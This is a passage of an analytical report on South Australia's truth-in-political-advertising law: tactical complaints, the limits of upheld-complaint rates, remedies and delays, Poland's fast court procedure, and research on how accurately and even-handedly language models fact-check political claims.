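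The commission posted only that the account "may be in breach" of the Act. In the Premier of South Australia's press release *Liberals in hiding as Electoral Commission resorts to tweeting them*, the Labor minister Tom Koutsantonis asked whether the Liberals were avoiding the commission so they wouldn't have to withdraw "misleading material". The Liberals withdrew the advertisement minutes before the polls closed. Labor's complaint may well have been both justified and tactical, but the share of complaints upheld can't show whether a complaint was tactical.

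A party that has been complained about can use lawyers' letters to cause delay. ECSA noticed that advertisers disputed its requests more often in 2022 than before. Several times they exchanged repeated letters with the commission about how to word or publish a retraction, which held up some retractions for days. In a November 2024 by-election in the seat of Black, the Liberals indicated that their lawyers were considering the commissioner's decision. Some letters are real objections, because a party that thinks the commissioner is wrong cannot appeal and can only argue by letter or refuse to comply.

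Renwick and Palese pointed out that complaining is risky because the target of a failed complaint can claim that the commission has certified its honesty. The failure wouldn't justify that claim, since the commissioner may have rejected the complaint because the statement was an opinion or the error was small. The risk should still discourage weak complaints, but it doesn't seem to have discouraged them much in 2022, when 83 complaints failed, perhaps because few voters heard about the failures.

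### Whether parties really do this

Hill and colleagues wrote in their 2022 book that there was so far no evidence that parties had misused section 113. Ng concluded from interviews two years later that parties had misused it in 2018 and 2022. These conclusions conflict less than they seem to. The book's latest South Australian examples date from 2021, so it offers little evidence about the 2022 election. Its account of 2018 drew on the commission's report. Such reports record what a complaint alleged and how it ended, but not why it was lodged, so one would expect them to contain no evidence of misuse even if half the complaints were tactical.

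In 2019, Prospect's *A new approach to conducting elections* similarly described the South Australian and New Zealand systems as working "without much controversy", though with limited impact. The article adds little independent support, because it is about the same University College London research that Hill and colleagues relied on for the count of 27 requests.

Interviews can reveal motives. Ng's most convincing interviewee is a former party official who called the law "a tool in the toolkit to be exploited" and blamed all the parties equally. Politicians readily accuse their opponents of bad faith, so someone who also blames their own side is easier to believe. David Gully, the former deputy commissioner, had seen no sign of parties exploiting the law up to the 2010 election, which makes it less likely that the interviewees were just describing how campaigns always feel.

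However, the finding rests on a few people's memories of elections two and six years earlier. A campaign worker who has to answer five complaints in a week will probably suspect a plot even if there isn't one. Farrell also writes that parties have increasingly weaponised the commission's rulings, but cites research with former political staffers that may well be Ng's.

The commission's figures offer a rough check on whether parties were flooding one another with complaints. If they were, there should be many complaints and a low success rate. The 2022 figures fit that pattern, as complaints tripled and 71 per cent of them led to a finding of no breach. But other changes could also explain the figures. ECSA introduced an online complaint form for that election, and more of the campaign had moved to social media, where opponents can see and copy each other's advertisements within minutes.

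The 2018 figures don't fit well with the claim that parties used complaints as a tactic. All the parties and the public together made only 38 complaints, and most of those that the commission could assess were justified. The 14 without enough evidence may have been attempts to waste an opponent's time, or may have been careless. ECSA's explanation is that most complainants ignored the instructions on the form. The case for tactical use is therefore fairly good for 2022, but for 2018 it depends almost entirely on what the interviewees remember.

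In Canberra, Ng found no evidence of tactical complaints in 2024. With three complaints in the whole campaign, that is what one would expect.

ECSA's voter surveys show no clear sign that tactical complaints have damaged its reputation. The share of voters who agreed that it had run the election impartially fell from 93 per cent in 2014 to 79 per cent in 2018, then recovered to 85 per cent in 2022, the year of the surge in complaints. Only about 4 per cent disagreed each time. The most common reason given for the 2018 fall was a redrawing of electoral boundaries that some voters thought unfair. The surveys asked about the election as a whole, so a small loss of trust caused by advertising decisions might not show up in the results.

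For the 2026 election, ECSA told candidates that complaints had to be submitted through its online portal with proof attached, that its staff would not do their own research, and that they would not investigate complaints without merit. These rules should make it harder to flood ECSA with complaints. They may also turn away a voter who rightly thinks a leaflet misstates the hospital budget but doesn't know how to find the correct figure.

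### What an upheld rate can't measure

Stricter rules for complaints would probably raise the share of complaints upheld, even if the advertisements stayed the same. This is a selection effect, because the share depends on how people choose the cases as well as on what the cases contain.

Suppose that two parties each publish 100 factual claims, ten of which are materially false. Party A has a large legal team and complains about eight of party B's false claims and two of B's acceptable ones. Party B can afford only two complaints, both about false claims by A. A commissioner who never makes a mistake upholds ten of the 12 complaints. The upheld rate is 83 per cent, although only 10 per cent of the published claims were false. Eight of the findings are against B and two are against A, so B looks four times as untruthful even though both parties made the same number of false claims.

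At the next election the parties repeat all of this, but A adds 28 hopeless complaints to keep B busy. The commissioner upholds ten of the 40 complaints, so the success rate drops to 25 per cent. A newspaper might report that political advertising had become much more honest, even though the advertising had not changed.

The same point can be put as a formula. Let f be the share of claims that are false, r the share of false claims that somebody reports, and a the share of acceptable claims that somebody reports. If the commissioner makes no mistakes,

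upheld rate = (f × r) / (f × r + (1 − f) × a)

In the first election of the example, f is 0.1, r is 0.5 and a is about 0.011. A regulator publishes the upheld rate, but nobody knows the other three numbers, so a change in any of them could explain a change in the rate. South Australia's rate could have fallen from 39 to 21 per cent whether false advertising increased, decreased or stayed the same.

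To measure f, researchers would instead need to draw a random sample of authorised advertisements, perhaps giving more weight to those that more people saw, and have each one checked by people who don't know which party published it. Meta's and Google's public libraries of political advertisements would make this feasible for much online advertising. Unlike a count of complaints, this method would also show how many false claims nobody complained about.

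### Who asks Grok, and about whose posts

Anyone on X can ask whether a post is true by tagging xAI's chatbot Grok in a reply, and Grok answers publicly below the post. This resembles a complaint, but it takes a few seconds and requires no evidence.

For *@Grok Is This True?* (2025), Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh and David Rand collected almost 1.7 million requests for fact-checks, written in English from February to September 2025 and addressed to Grok or to the bot of Perplexity, an AI search company. These requests made up 7.6 per cent of users' direct exchanges with the two bots, and most concerned politics, economics and current events.

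The people who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats. Among those who asked Perplexity it was the other way round. Yet both bots rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate more often than posts from Democratic-leaning ones. (Neither bot was especially reliable: both agreed with professional fact-checkers less often than the fact-checkers agreed with one another.)

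Across the two bots, the gap appeared whether mostly Republicans or mostly Democrats were asking. This counts against the simplest version of the idea that hostile users create the gap by singling out the other side's worst posts, but selection could still play a part. People see many posts from accounts they agree with, so a Republican user may be checking a doubtful claim from their own side before repeating it. The bots could also share a political lean, or Republican-leaning accounts may really have posted more false claims. The logs alone don't show how much each of these contributed.

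Jennifer Allen, Cameron Martel and David Rand (2022) found direct evidence that people prefer to challenge their opponents. In *Birds of a Feather Don't Fact-Check Each Other*, they studied Birdwatch, where volunteers on Twitter (now X) wrote corrective notes on misleading posts. The volunteers were more likely to write negative notes about posts from the other political side and to rate that side's notes as unhelpful.

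Birdwatch became Community Notes, which publishes a note only if raters who usually disagree both find it helpful. In a separate study, Renault, Mosleh and Rand found that 2.3 times as many posts by Republicans as by Democrats were flagged as misleading under that system. Requiring cross-party agreement protects well against biased verdicts, which makes this figure more informative than a count of complaints. It protects less well against biased selection, because volunteers still decide which posts to write about.

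Some people tag Grok to win an argument. *Grok in the Wild* (Mei et al., 2026) sorted more than 40,000 exchanges by Grok's role. Grok most often provided information, but it also served as an arbiter of truth, an advocate or an adversary in users' disputes. A user who posts "even Grok admits this is false" is acting much like a South Australian party that publicises an official ruling in its favour. But the audience is usually small, since half of Grok's replies had 20 views or fewer after two days.

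Most chatbots answer in private, and the questions often aren't about a particular post. In *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search*, Lennart Luettgau and colleagues (2025) surveyed about 2,500 people in Britain. They estimated that up to 32 per cent of chatbot users, or 13 per cent of eligible voters, had used one for political information relevant to their vote in the week before the 2024 general election. These users have less reason to ask tactically, because a private question can't embarrass an opponent, but they can still choose which party's claims to doubt.

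### What a chatbot's operator could learn from its logs

An electoral commission learns about a false claim when somebody sends in a complaint. The operator of a popular chatbot could notice much earlier that thousands of people had started asking whether the polls close at six. The operator could tell from the questions which version of the claim was spreading, and from the follow-up questions which parts of the answer people hadn't understood. If the claim was about voting, the operator could check the official source and correct the model's answer the same afternoon.

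Operators can also use logs to check whether a model judges the same claim consistently. Some users will ask "is this true?" and others will say "help me debunk this". If the model calls the claim accurate for the first group and false for the second, its verdict depends on the user's wording, and the operator can see this without knowing which verdict is right. A burst of nearly identical requests about one candidate, mostly from new accounts, would suggest an organised campaign, much as 30 complaints from one party's lawyers would suggest one to a commissioner.

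An operator can't use the logs to work out what share of political claims are false or to rank the parties by honesty. The formula for the upheld rate applies here too, but the model's mistakes add a complication. If the model marks 40 per cent of one party's queried posts as false and 25 per cent of another's, the difference may come from the posts, the users who selected them or the model. An operator that published these percentages as a measure of honesty would repeat the imaginary newspaper's error with far more cases, which would make the figures look more impressive.

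People's reasons for asking are mostly invisible too. Someone who asks whether the government closed four hospitals may believe the claim, doubt it or be writing a leaflet that makes it. Researchers studying X could estimate users' politics from their public accounts, but the operator of a private chatbot would have to infer party loyalties from people's conversations, and many users would reasonably object to that.

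The operator could fill some of these gaps with little effort. It could draw its own random sample of political posts, have people check them without seeing who wrote them, and compare the results with those for the posts users asked about, to see how unusual the queried posts are. The operator could also group requests by claim, so that a claim repeated by 10,000 users counts once.

How posts are selected for checking matters most when users' requests trigger action. Suppose a platform has its model examine any post that 500 users query, and labels the post if the model finds it false. A party with a few thousand active supporters could have nearly all of its opponents' doubtful posts examined while its own went unchecked. Even if every label were correct, the platform would still correct one side far more than the other. Choosing posts by how many people have seen them, plus some at random,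 would give organised supporters less control over which posts the model examines.

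## Withdrawals, retractions, penalties and the problem of time

An upheld complaint doesn't help voters until somebody withdraws or corrects the advertisement. Remedies under South Australia's Electoral Act range from a letter to a fresh election, and almost every breach the commissioner has found in recent years ended with one of the mildest.

### From a private letter to a new election

The process begins with a private letter to the advertiser. The commissioner, Mick Sherry, told Ng that an advertiser may have until the next morning to respond if polling day is a week away, but only two hours on polling day. If Sherry finds a breach, he usually asks the advertiser to stop publishing and to issue a retraction in words he supplies. The retraction normally has to appear where the advertisement did, for example on the same Facebook account. If a party delivered misleading flyers to 30,000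 homes on the eve of the vote, it would have no time to deliver corrections to them all, so he would ask for a newspaper notice, a Facebook post or a media release.

| Remedy | Who imposes it | Known use in South Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Commissioner | 3 in 2018, 2 in 2022 |
| Request to stop publishing | Commissioner | 9 in 2018, 11 in 2022 |
| Request for a retraction in set words | Commissioner | 7 in 2018, 9 in 2022 |
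| Order to withdraw or retract | Supreme Court | None that Sherry knew of |
| Prosecution and fine | Criminal court | A few cases in the 1990s, one council candidate in 2018 |
| Voided election | Court of Disputed Returns | None known under section 113 |

ECSA lists only one outcome for each allegation in 2022, so the table may miss cases where Sherry asked for both a withdrawal and a retraction.

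The Court of Disputed Returns is the Supreme Court sitting to hear election petitions. The petitions in *King*, *Featherston* and *Hanna* all failed, and nobody lodged one after the 2018 or 2022 election. Shteyman recalls that the court once forced a new election over a Liberal advertisement, in the Adelaide seat now called Dunstan. That followed the 1979 election, before section 113 existed.

A petitioner has to show that the misleading advertising affected the result. If a candidate wins by 150 votes, the loser must show that the falsehood changed the minds of 76 people among some 20,000 who voted in secret. Former premier Jay Weatherill suggested to Ng that in a close contest the person who told the lie should have to prove that it made no difference. But a winner could hardly ever prove that either, so the change would void most close elections in which the winning side had breached the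 section, even through an honest mistake. Under British law, no one has to prove that the falsehood changed the result when the winner is personally at fault, and Woolas lost his seat without such proof.

### Why so few cases reach a criminal court

In 1997 the commissioner gained the power to request withdrawals and retractions. Before that, prosecution was the main way to enforce the section. David Gully, the former deputy commissioner, told Ng that prosecutors had won cases against both major parties by the time he joined the commission in 1998. He also said that Labor-aligned unionists had pleaded guilty over material about a Liberal MP, Sam Bass. After the late 1990s there was a long gap in prosecutions, until a council candidate was prosecuted in 2018.

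Gully said that some commissioners had been keener to prosecute than others. The timing suggests that prosecutions also declined because the law began to allow requests for withdrawal, which largely replaced them. Sherry reviews the complaints after each election and considers whether the evidence would satisfy a criminal court. By then the advertiser has usually complied and the winner has taken office, so a trial would mainly prolong an argument between the parties. The commissioner found 24 breaches at the 2022 election, but ECSA referred no cases for prosecution.

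Gully feared that parties would see the commission as a "toothless tiger", and raised the option of proving the offence on the balance of probabilities. That would be a worrying standard for a criminal conviction. A civil penalty, which is a fine without a conviction, suits that standard better, and the federal bill that lapsed in 2025 took that approach.

### Headlines and fines

Weatherill was much more worried about headlines than about fines. A campaign lasts about four weeks, and he expected an adverse finding to be a major story that would lose the party a day of campaigning, so Labor's head office would not approve campaign material without a file of supporting evidence. Mike Rann, another former premier, also thought a public finding mid-campaign was damaging, and doubted that a A$10,000 fine would deter groups with billionaire backers.

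Simple arithmetic supports them. If one breach in ten led to the maximum fine of A$25,000, a far higher rate than now, a breach would cost A$2,500 on average. Nick Tyrrell, president of the Canberra Liberals, thought a party might spend tens or even hundreds of thousands of dollars to run an advertisement in prime time.

Publicity is a crude penalty, though. Weatherill complained that a small technical error could attract as much attention as a big lie about a central issue. He also said that a party expecting a bad finding can exploit this by stalling for as long as possible, finding some trivial breach by its opponent, and leaving voters with the impression that both sides are equally bad. Parties also exaggerate findings against their opponents. On the eve of the November 2024 by-election in Black, the Premier of South Australia (2024) announced that the commissioner had found the Liberals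 "lied" about a 30 per cent rise in state fees and charges, but a finding under section 113 cannot show that a party lied.

The evidence that publicity deters comes mostly from party insiders. It is convincing about their habits, such as keeping evidence files and consulting lawyers, but less convincing about what a party will do when an election is close. In both 2018 and 2022, a party won government despite receiving an adverse finding in the final week, though the finding may have lost it votes.

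### When a party refuses

Aemon Bourke, Labor's state secretary, gave Ng an example of refusal. A week before the 2022 election, the commissioner asked Labor to withdraw a statement that had been in circulation for at least eight weeks. Labor disagreed, replied with a letter and left the advertisement unchanged, and the commissioner did not pursue the matter. Bourke didn't name the advertisement. It may not have been the one claiming that ambulance ramping was "worse than ever", because InDaily's *Barbs fly as leaders make their final poll pitch* (2022) dates the order to withdraw that one to one or two days before the vote. The New Daily (2022) also reported that Labor eventually retracted it.

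Bourke called this refusal relatively unprecedented but allowed that there might be others, and there was at least one four years earlier. Three days before that year's vote, Steven Marshall, then the Liberal leader, received a request to retract his claim about energy savings. He declined and repeated the figure of $302 a year, according to InDaily's *Marshall doubles down on energy claims as Electoral Commissioner flexes muscles* (2018). The Labor senator who received a similar request that week retracted on the day the finding was reported, according to SBS. Weatherill remembered the Liberals ignoring the request they received.

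Sherry, who was commissioner at both elections, said that parties generally comply "in all cases" once he has decided. Bourke is more reliable here because he was describing his own party's refusal. When a party refuses, the commissioner has only a few days left to go to the Supreme Court and prove the breach beyond reasonable doubt, and parties have now seen that he may not try.

A party with a real objection has few other options. A commission spokeswoman told InDaily in 2018 that the decisions were "reviewable", but this meant only that a party could ask the commission to reconsider. Gully mentioned the idea of sending these disputes to the state's administrative tribunal, with a right of appeal. That would be fairer to advertisers but take even longer.

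### Late decisions

Independents for Canberra complained about a Labor advertisement three and a half weeks before the territory's 2024 election. Ng reports that the commissioner decided a day or two before polling. He rejected the complaint, so the delay did not keep an unlawful advertisement on air, but it left the party no time to dispute a decision it thought wrong. The complaint about the words attributed to Leanne Castley succeeded, but that advertisement had run for weeks, and news of the decision came on the Friday, the day before the vote.

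Complaints in South Australia have also been slow to resolve. Marshall conceded the main problem with the $302 figure in October 2017, but the finding did not come until March 2018. Weatherill recalled that Labor had complained roughly two months before the election, and that the Liberals kept supplying information and demanding natural justice (a fair chance to respond). Bourke said that in the 2024 Dunstan by-election, Labor complained about a supposed "new GP patient tax" a week or so before the vote, and the decision came at around 5 pm on polling day, after many people had voted early.

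ECSA aims to resolve most complaints within five business days, but in 2022 it missed that target in most cases. It has to ask the advertiser for comment and then often go back to the complainant, though it can decide fairly quickly once it has everything it needs. Sam Hooper, the Liberal volunteer who worked on complaints, thought serious ones were held up behind trivial ones, and suggested a limit of two or three days.

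South Africa's election authorities have tried starting the retraction period earlier. Under a 2026 code, parties must retract false information within 36 hours of becoming aware of it (Naki, 2026, *IEC vows strict implementation of fake news code*). A rule like this can work without waiting for an official finding when the party admits its mistake. It will do less about claims that a party insists are true.

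### Corrections that fewer people see

Labor's advertisement about Castley ran on television during the Australian Football League grand final. The retraction appeared on social media, where Tyrrell thought a few hundred people might see it. He compared this unfavourably with the Australian Press Council's rules, which require a newspaper to correct a front-page error on the front page.

Parties can further reduce the number of people who see a retraction. Hooper told Ng that a party may post one late at night, or publish something else straight afterwards so that fewer people notice it. Gully remembered parties repeating their accusations in their retractions, until the commission insisted that they put any rebuttal in a separate message.

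Ng recommends that retractions run in the same medium and time slot as the original, with similar paid promotion on social media. That would help, but if 40 per cent of voters see an advertisement and a separate random 40 per cent see the correction, 60 per cent of the people who saw the advertisement never see it corrected. Running both during the same programme would do better, because many of the same people would be watching, but a correction to an advertisement shown during a grand final would have to wait a year for the next one.

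Australian broadcasting law bans election advertising on television and radio from the end of the Wednesday before polling day until the polls close, and the ban covers retractions. A party that broadcasts a false claim on that Wednesday therefore can't lawfully broadcast a correction on Thursday. The blackout had begun by the time the Castley decision became news, so a television retraction was no longer possible before the vote. The order to withdraw Labor's ramping advertisement in 2022 came on a Thursday night, after the blackout would already have taken any broadcast version off the air.

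The blackout does not apply online, so a false claim can keep circulating there. Ng would abolish the blackout wherever a truth-in-political-advertising law applies. A narrower reform would exempt retractions that the commissioner has requested and keep the blackout for everything else. Parliament could also let commissioners publish corrections themselves, as a 2021 federal bill by Zali Steggall proposed, so that an uncooperative party couldn't delay them.

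### Poland's 24-hour rule

Under Poland's Election Code of 2011, which kept a procedure from earlier election laws, a candidate or a party's election committee can ask a regional court to act against false information in campaign material. The court must rule within 24 hours. The losing side then has 24 hours to appeal, and the appeal court, whose decision is final, has another 24 hours to rule. The court can ban further publication, confiscate the material, and order a correction, an apology or a payment to charity of up to 100,000 złoty. Whoever is ordered to publish a correction must do so within 48 hours. If everyone meets these deadlines, a successful complaint filed on Monday morning leads to a published correction by Saturday morning, even after an appeal.

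The procedure can be used against powerful people. In September 2018, during a local election campaign, a Warsaw appeal court ordered the prime minister, Mateusz Morawiecki, to correct on national television a claim he had made in a speech about spending on local roads. A lower court had rejected the complaint. Both rulings came within two weeks of the speech.

The European Court of Human Rights has criticised how Polish courts used the fast procedure under the older laws. *Kwiecień v. Poland* (2007) concerned an open letter that Zygmunt Kwiecień sent before the 1998 local elections, criticising the record of the head of a district office and urging him not to stand. Polish courts treated the letter as a series of false factual claims and ordered Kwiecień to correct them, apologise and pay money. The European Court held that this violated his freedom of expression. Much of the letter was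 opinion about a public official, but the Polish courts had demanded proof of it as if it were fact. The European Court accepted that election disputes need quick decisions, but said that speed must not unduly reduce the procedural protection of the parties, especially the defendant.

*Brzeziński v. Poland* (2019) was similar. Zenon Brzeziński, a candidate in the 2006 local elections, had published a booklet criticising local politicians. A court banned further distribution and ordered a correction, an apology and a payment to charity. The Strasbourg judges found that the Polish courts had immediately classed the statements as lies and required Brzeziński to prove them true, without properly considering whether he had a reasonable basis for them. They also thought the combined sanctions could discourage others from speaking.

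Neither judgment condemned the 24-hour deadline itself. But a judge with one day can't call many witnesses or wait for an archive to find a document, so the burden of proof will decide more cases. In Poland the speakers bore that burden. If the complainants had borne it, the same deadline would have left more false claims uncorrected. The deadline does much less harm when a public record settles the matter, as hospital data did for the ramping advertisement, than when a party alleges a secret plan.

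How long to wait also depends on how much harm the advertisement does in the meantime. Suppose that wrongly ordering a withdrawal does 10 units of harm, and a false advertisement does 1 unit for each day it runs. After one day, the evidence makes the claim 80 per cent likely to be false. The expected harm from ordering a withdrawal now is 0.2 × 10 = 2 units. If the commissioner needed another ten days to be certain, the expected harm from waiting would be 0.8 × 10 = 8 units, so it would be better to act now. Waiting would be better if certainty were only two days away, because the expected harm would fall to 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 units.

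A milder first step makes early action safer. Josh Teague, a Liberal member of the South Australian parliament, suggested to Ng that the commissioner could say publicly that a claim appears incorrect and let both sides give their views. But opponents may present even a tentative statement as a verdict, as a Labor minister nearly did in the Dunstan by-election.

### What a model could borrow

A voter can learn from a language model within seconds that ambulances spent fewer hours ramped in February 2022 than in the previous October. But the party behind the advertisement gets no hearing and usually no appeal, which is less than it would get in a Polish court. The model's first answer is best treated as provisional, especially if a platform will act on it.

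Published reasons are the easiest safeguard to carry over. If the model gives both monthly figures and names their source, the reader can check them, and Labor can point out if some other measure of ramping was at its worst. A platform can link a label to the same explanation. A model could do better here than South Australia's commission, which has no system for publishing its findings.

Letting people contest a verdict takes more work. The operator of a model could accept documents from the person or party whose claim the model had judged, have a human review them, and publish the result. The European Union's Digital Services Act already requires most online platforms to give reasons when they remove or demote a user's post, and to offer a complaints process whose decisions are not fully automated. Those rules may not cover a warning label that leaves the post fully visible, or a chatbot's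 private answer. Parties would probably contest verdicts for tactical reasons, as they have used complaints, so the operator would need to ask for evidence and reject repeat submissions. It would also need deadlines that fit the consequences, since a review that takes five working days would come too late for a candidate whose post a platform hid four days before the vote.

Operators should also correct their own mistakes where users will see them, because fixing the model only helps people who ask later. A chatbot company has an advantage over a television advertiser because it may still have the conversations in which the mistake appeared. It could add a correction to each one and notify the user. But this would mean searching people's political conversations, which some users would object to, and it wouldn't reach anyone who had deleted the chat or asked without an account. The company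 would have to rely on a public list of corrections to reach those people, and few are likely to read it.

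## How accurately language models judge political claims, and whether their errors lean

The number of corrections an operator would need to publish depends on how often its model is wrong. Researchers usually estimate the error rate by giving a model claims that professional fact-checkers have already rated and counting how often it agrees with the ratings. Much of this research uses claims from PolitiFact, whose public archive goes back to 2007.

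### Fifteen models and six grades

In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. Each model received a claim and the name of whoever made it, and had to choose one of PolitiFact's six grades or answer that it did not have enough information. The main comparison used the same 6,137 claims for every model.

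The researchers scored the answers by macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each grade, so a rare grade counts as much as a common one. A model that always chose "False", the most common grade and the right answer for 31 per cent of the claims, would have a macro F1 of only about 0.08.

Some of the models had extra training in reasoning, and some could search the web. In a further round, the researchers also gave every model summaries of the PolitiFact articles most similar to the claim, from a database of about 24,000. These are some of the results with six summaries:

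| Model | Claim only | Web search | Curated summaries | Search and summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.25 | – | 0.89 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0.31 | – | 0.89 | – |
| o1 (reasoning) | 0.38 | – | 0.91 | – |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.14 | – | 0.38 | – |

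Without help, GPT-4o matched PolitiFact's grade for 27 per cent of the claims. Always answering "false" would have scored higher on simple accuracy. Reasoning made little difference. Where it helped, the gain averaged 0.06, and Google's reasoning model did slightly worse than its standard one.

Web search helped OpenAI's models a great deal but didn't help Google's, probably because Google's rarely found anything to cite. GPT-4o's gain is hard to interpret because 46 per cent of its answers linked to PolitiFact's own article about the claim, so it had often found the verdict it was being scored against.

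The same problem affects the curated summaries even more. Every summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and 98 per cent of the time the right summary was among the six. A model could therefore score well by recognising the matching summary and copying its verdict. DeVerna and colleagues conclude that models fail mainly because they lack the right information, and that they use it well once they have it. The experiment doesn't quite establish that, because the researchers never supplied the evidence without the verdict. It does show that most models with a good archive can deal reliably with a claim that somebody has already checked. This is useful because politicians repeat themselves, but it doesn't help with new claims, such as those in a flyer that a party posted this morning.

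Newer models have replaced all 15, so the scores in the table are out of date. The problem with the answer key would affect a test of any model that can search the web.

### Newer models, with only two answers

In *From Leniency to Suspicion*, AlDahoul and Zaki (2026) tested seven commercial models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on 800 PolitiFact claims in October 2026. They left out PolitiFact's middle grades, grouped the rest as true or false, and did not let the models search the web. They scored each model by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of true claims and the share of false claims it gets right. Random guessing would score about 0.5.

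The scores ranged from 0.62 for GPT-5.4 mini to 0.79 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The two weakest models, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, called 68 to 70 per cent of the true claims false. A model that does this can score 0.62 only if it also catches more than 90 per cent of the false claims, so these two models called most claims false, whether true or not, rather than guessing at random.

*Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) found the same tendency in GPT-5.4 mini with a different method. The researchers had the model score how misleading 2,159 PolitiFact claims were. It scored false claims higher on average than true ones (0.914 against 0.727), but both averages were towards the top of the scale. With a cut-off of 0.86, it correctly identified 92 per cent of false and mostly false claims but only 52 per cent of true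 and mostly true ones.

One of the claims in AlDahoul and Zaki's study was that Connecticut's take on slot machines is 25 cents on the dollar. That figure may be missing from the training data of a model that cannot search, and asking whether a post is true suggests that something may be wrong with it. These two factors could explain the suspicion, though neither study tested this.

These results don't show much progress since 2023, when, as DeVerna and colleagues recount, an older OpenAI model reached nearly 70 per cent accuracy on PolitiFact claims sorted into true and false. But the comparison is loose, because the claims and scoring differ and AlDahoul and Zaki ran the newer models with reasoning switched off or set low. The companies have since released stronger models. The 2026 figures are best read as showing how models perform on a cheap, quick setting, which a platform labelling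 millions of posts would be tempted to use.

Truth-in-political-advertising laws cover only statements of fact, but this does not make claims easier for a model to judge. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025), which tested earlier models in several languages, found them particularly weak on factual statements.

### Why half the flags can be wrong

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 claims are false and the other 900 are acceptable, and that a model judges each kind correctly 90 per cent of the time. It would flag 90 of the false claims and 90 of the acceptable ones, so half of its flags would be wrong even though it judged 90 per cent of all the claims correctly.

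The result depends on the base rate, the share of false claims among those the model examines. This table gives the share of flags that are right, for the imaginary model and for one with the error rates of GPT-5.4 mini in the test with the 0.86 cut-off:

| Share of claims that are false | 90% right on both kinds | 92% right on false claims, 52% on acceptable ones |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 18% |
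| 50% | 90% | 66% |
| 90% | 99% | 95% |

PolitiFact's archive is towards the bottom of this table because fact-checkers mostly choose claims that look doubtful. About a quarter of the claims in DeVerna and colleagues' sample were true or mostly true, and *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) cites a count of only 11 per cent. An overly suspicious model therefore looks accurate on PolitiFact claims unless researchers score the true ones separately.

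Posts that users ask about seem to be closer to an even split between true and false. Wack and Warren collected 47,899 requests to Grok from January and February 2026. Where Grok gave a definite answer, it judged 51.4 per cent of the posts true. These are Grok's own verdicts, so they can't establish the real share of true posts, though a model from Perplexity agreed with about four in five of a sample. If half of the posts users ask about are true, a model with GPT-5.4 mini's error rates would be wrong about roughly a third of the posts it flagged as false.

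A platform that scanned every political post would probably be nearer the top row. If 100 of 1,000 claims were false, a model that caught 90 per cent of the false ones would make 90 correct flags. For nine in ten of its flags to be right, it could wrongly flag only ten of the 900 acceptable claims. It would have to pass almost 99 per cent of acceptable claims, far more than any of these tests found.

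### What agreement with a fact-checker measures

Suppose PolitiFact rates the claim about $5 million in overspending "half true" and a model rates it "mostly false". Either the model or PolitiFact may have the wrong figure. Or both may have the right figure, $3.8 million, but differ on how much the discrepancy matters. A benchmark counts the mismatch as the model's error in all these cases.

Disagreement among human fact-checkers gives some idea of how large this problem is. In *@Grok Is This True?*, the study of fact-checking requests on X, professional fact-checkers rated 100 of the posts that users had asked about. Grok agreed with them 54.5 per cent of the time and Perplexity 57.7 per cent, but the fact-checkers agreed with one another only 64 per cent of the time. A model as good as one of the fact-checkers would therefore have scored about 64 per cent, so it would be wrong to say that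 Grok made a mistake in 45 per cent of its answers. A later version of the study, which Wack and Warren cite, used 188 posts. In that version, Grok-3 agreed with the fact-checkers 57.9 per cent of the time, nearly as often as they agreed with one another (59.3 per cent).

Even if a model agrees with a fact-checker as often as two fact-checkers agree with each other, that doesn't prove the model is as reliable as a professional. The two fact-checkers may disagree mostly about how to grade partly false claims, while the model may disagree with a fact-checker because it invented a statistic. Somebody has to read the disagreements to tell these cases apart.

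Researchers can also build a better answer key. For *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), three annotators checked each claim from scratch and recorded the passage they relied on, and two more people settled the difficult cases. Two further annotators then relabelled 50 claims, and all three sets of labels agreed on 94 per cent of them. The fact-checkers on X agreed far less often, partly because they had to search for evidence, while the second group here was given the passages. The claims also came from chatbot answers instead of campaigns. At about US$7.50 a claim, a key for 1,000 claims would cost about $7,500, much less than the cost of wrongly pulping one run of leaflets.

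Some claims will remain ambiguous however many people check them. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) searches existing benchmarks for doubtful labels, corrects the mistakes and moves the ambiguous items to a separate set. A political benchmark could put "Driehaus voted FOR taxpayer-funded abortion" in such a set and score models on whether they explain the two meanings of "taxpayer-funded", not on which grade they choose.

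Another option is to replace the single fact-checker with readers who disagree about politics. *Can LLMs Contribute to Cooperative Fact-Checking?* describes a system that wrote 1,614 notes for X's Community Notes over three months. Raters judged them alongside human notes on the same posts. But because a note needs approval from both sides, an accurate note can fail if one side dislikes it.

### The same claim from a different speaker

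Researchers can test whether a model treats parties unequally by keeping the text of a claim fixed and changing the name attached to it. If the model doubts a claim about hospital closures when a Liberal politician makes it but accepts the same words from a Labor politician, it is treating the parties unequally. Researchers don't need to know whether the claim is true to run this test.

Germani and Spitale (2025) used this method in *Source framing triggers systematic bias in large language models*. They collected 192,000 assessments of 4,800 statements from four models and found that the named source changed how much a model agreed with identical text.

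Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2025), in *LLMs as annotators*, tested party names. They took 200 sentences about immigration from Austrian election manifestos and asked four models, all since replaced, whether each was positive, negative or neutral about immigration. The models judged every sentence without a party name and then with each of four parties' names:

| Party named | Change in "positive" answers | Change in "negative" answers |
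|---|---|---|
| Greens (left) | +13.9 points | −10.9 points |
| Social Democrats (centre-left) | +6.7 points | −5.6 points |
| Freedom Party (far right) | −15.9 points | +17.2 points |

Human coders in an earlier experiment also reacted to the names of the Greens and the Freedom Party, but not to those of the two centrist parties. The models reacted to all four names, even when told to ignore party labels.

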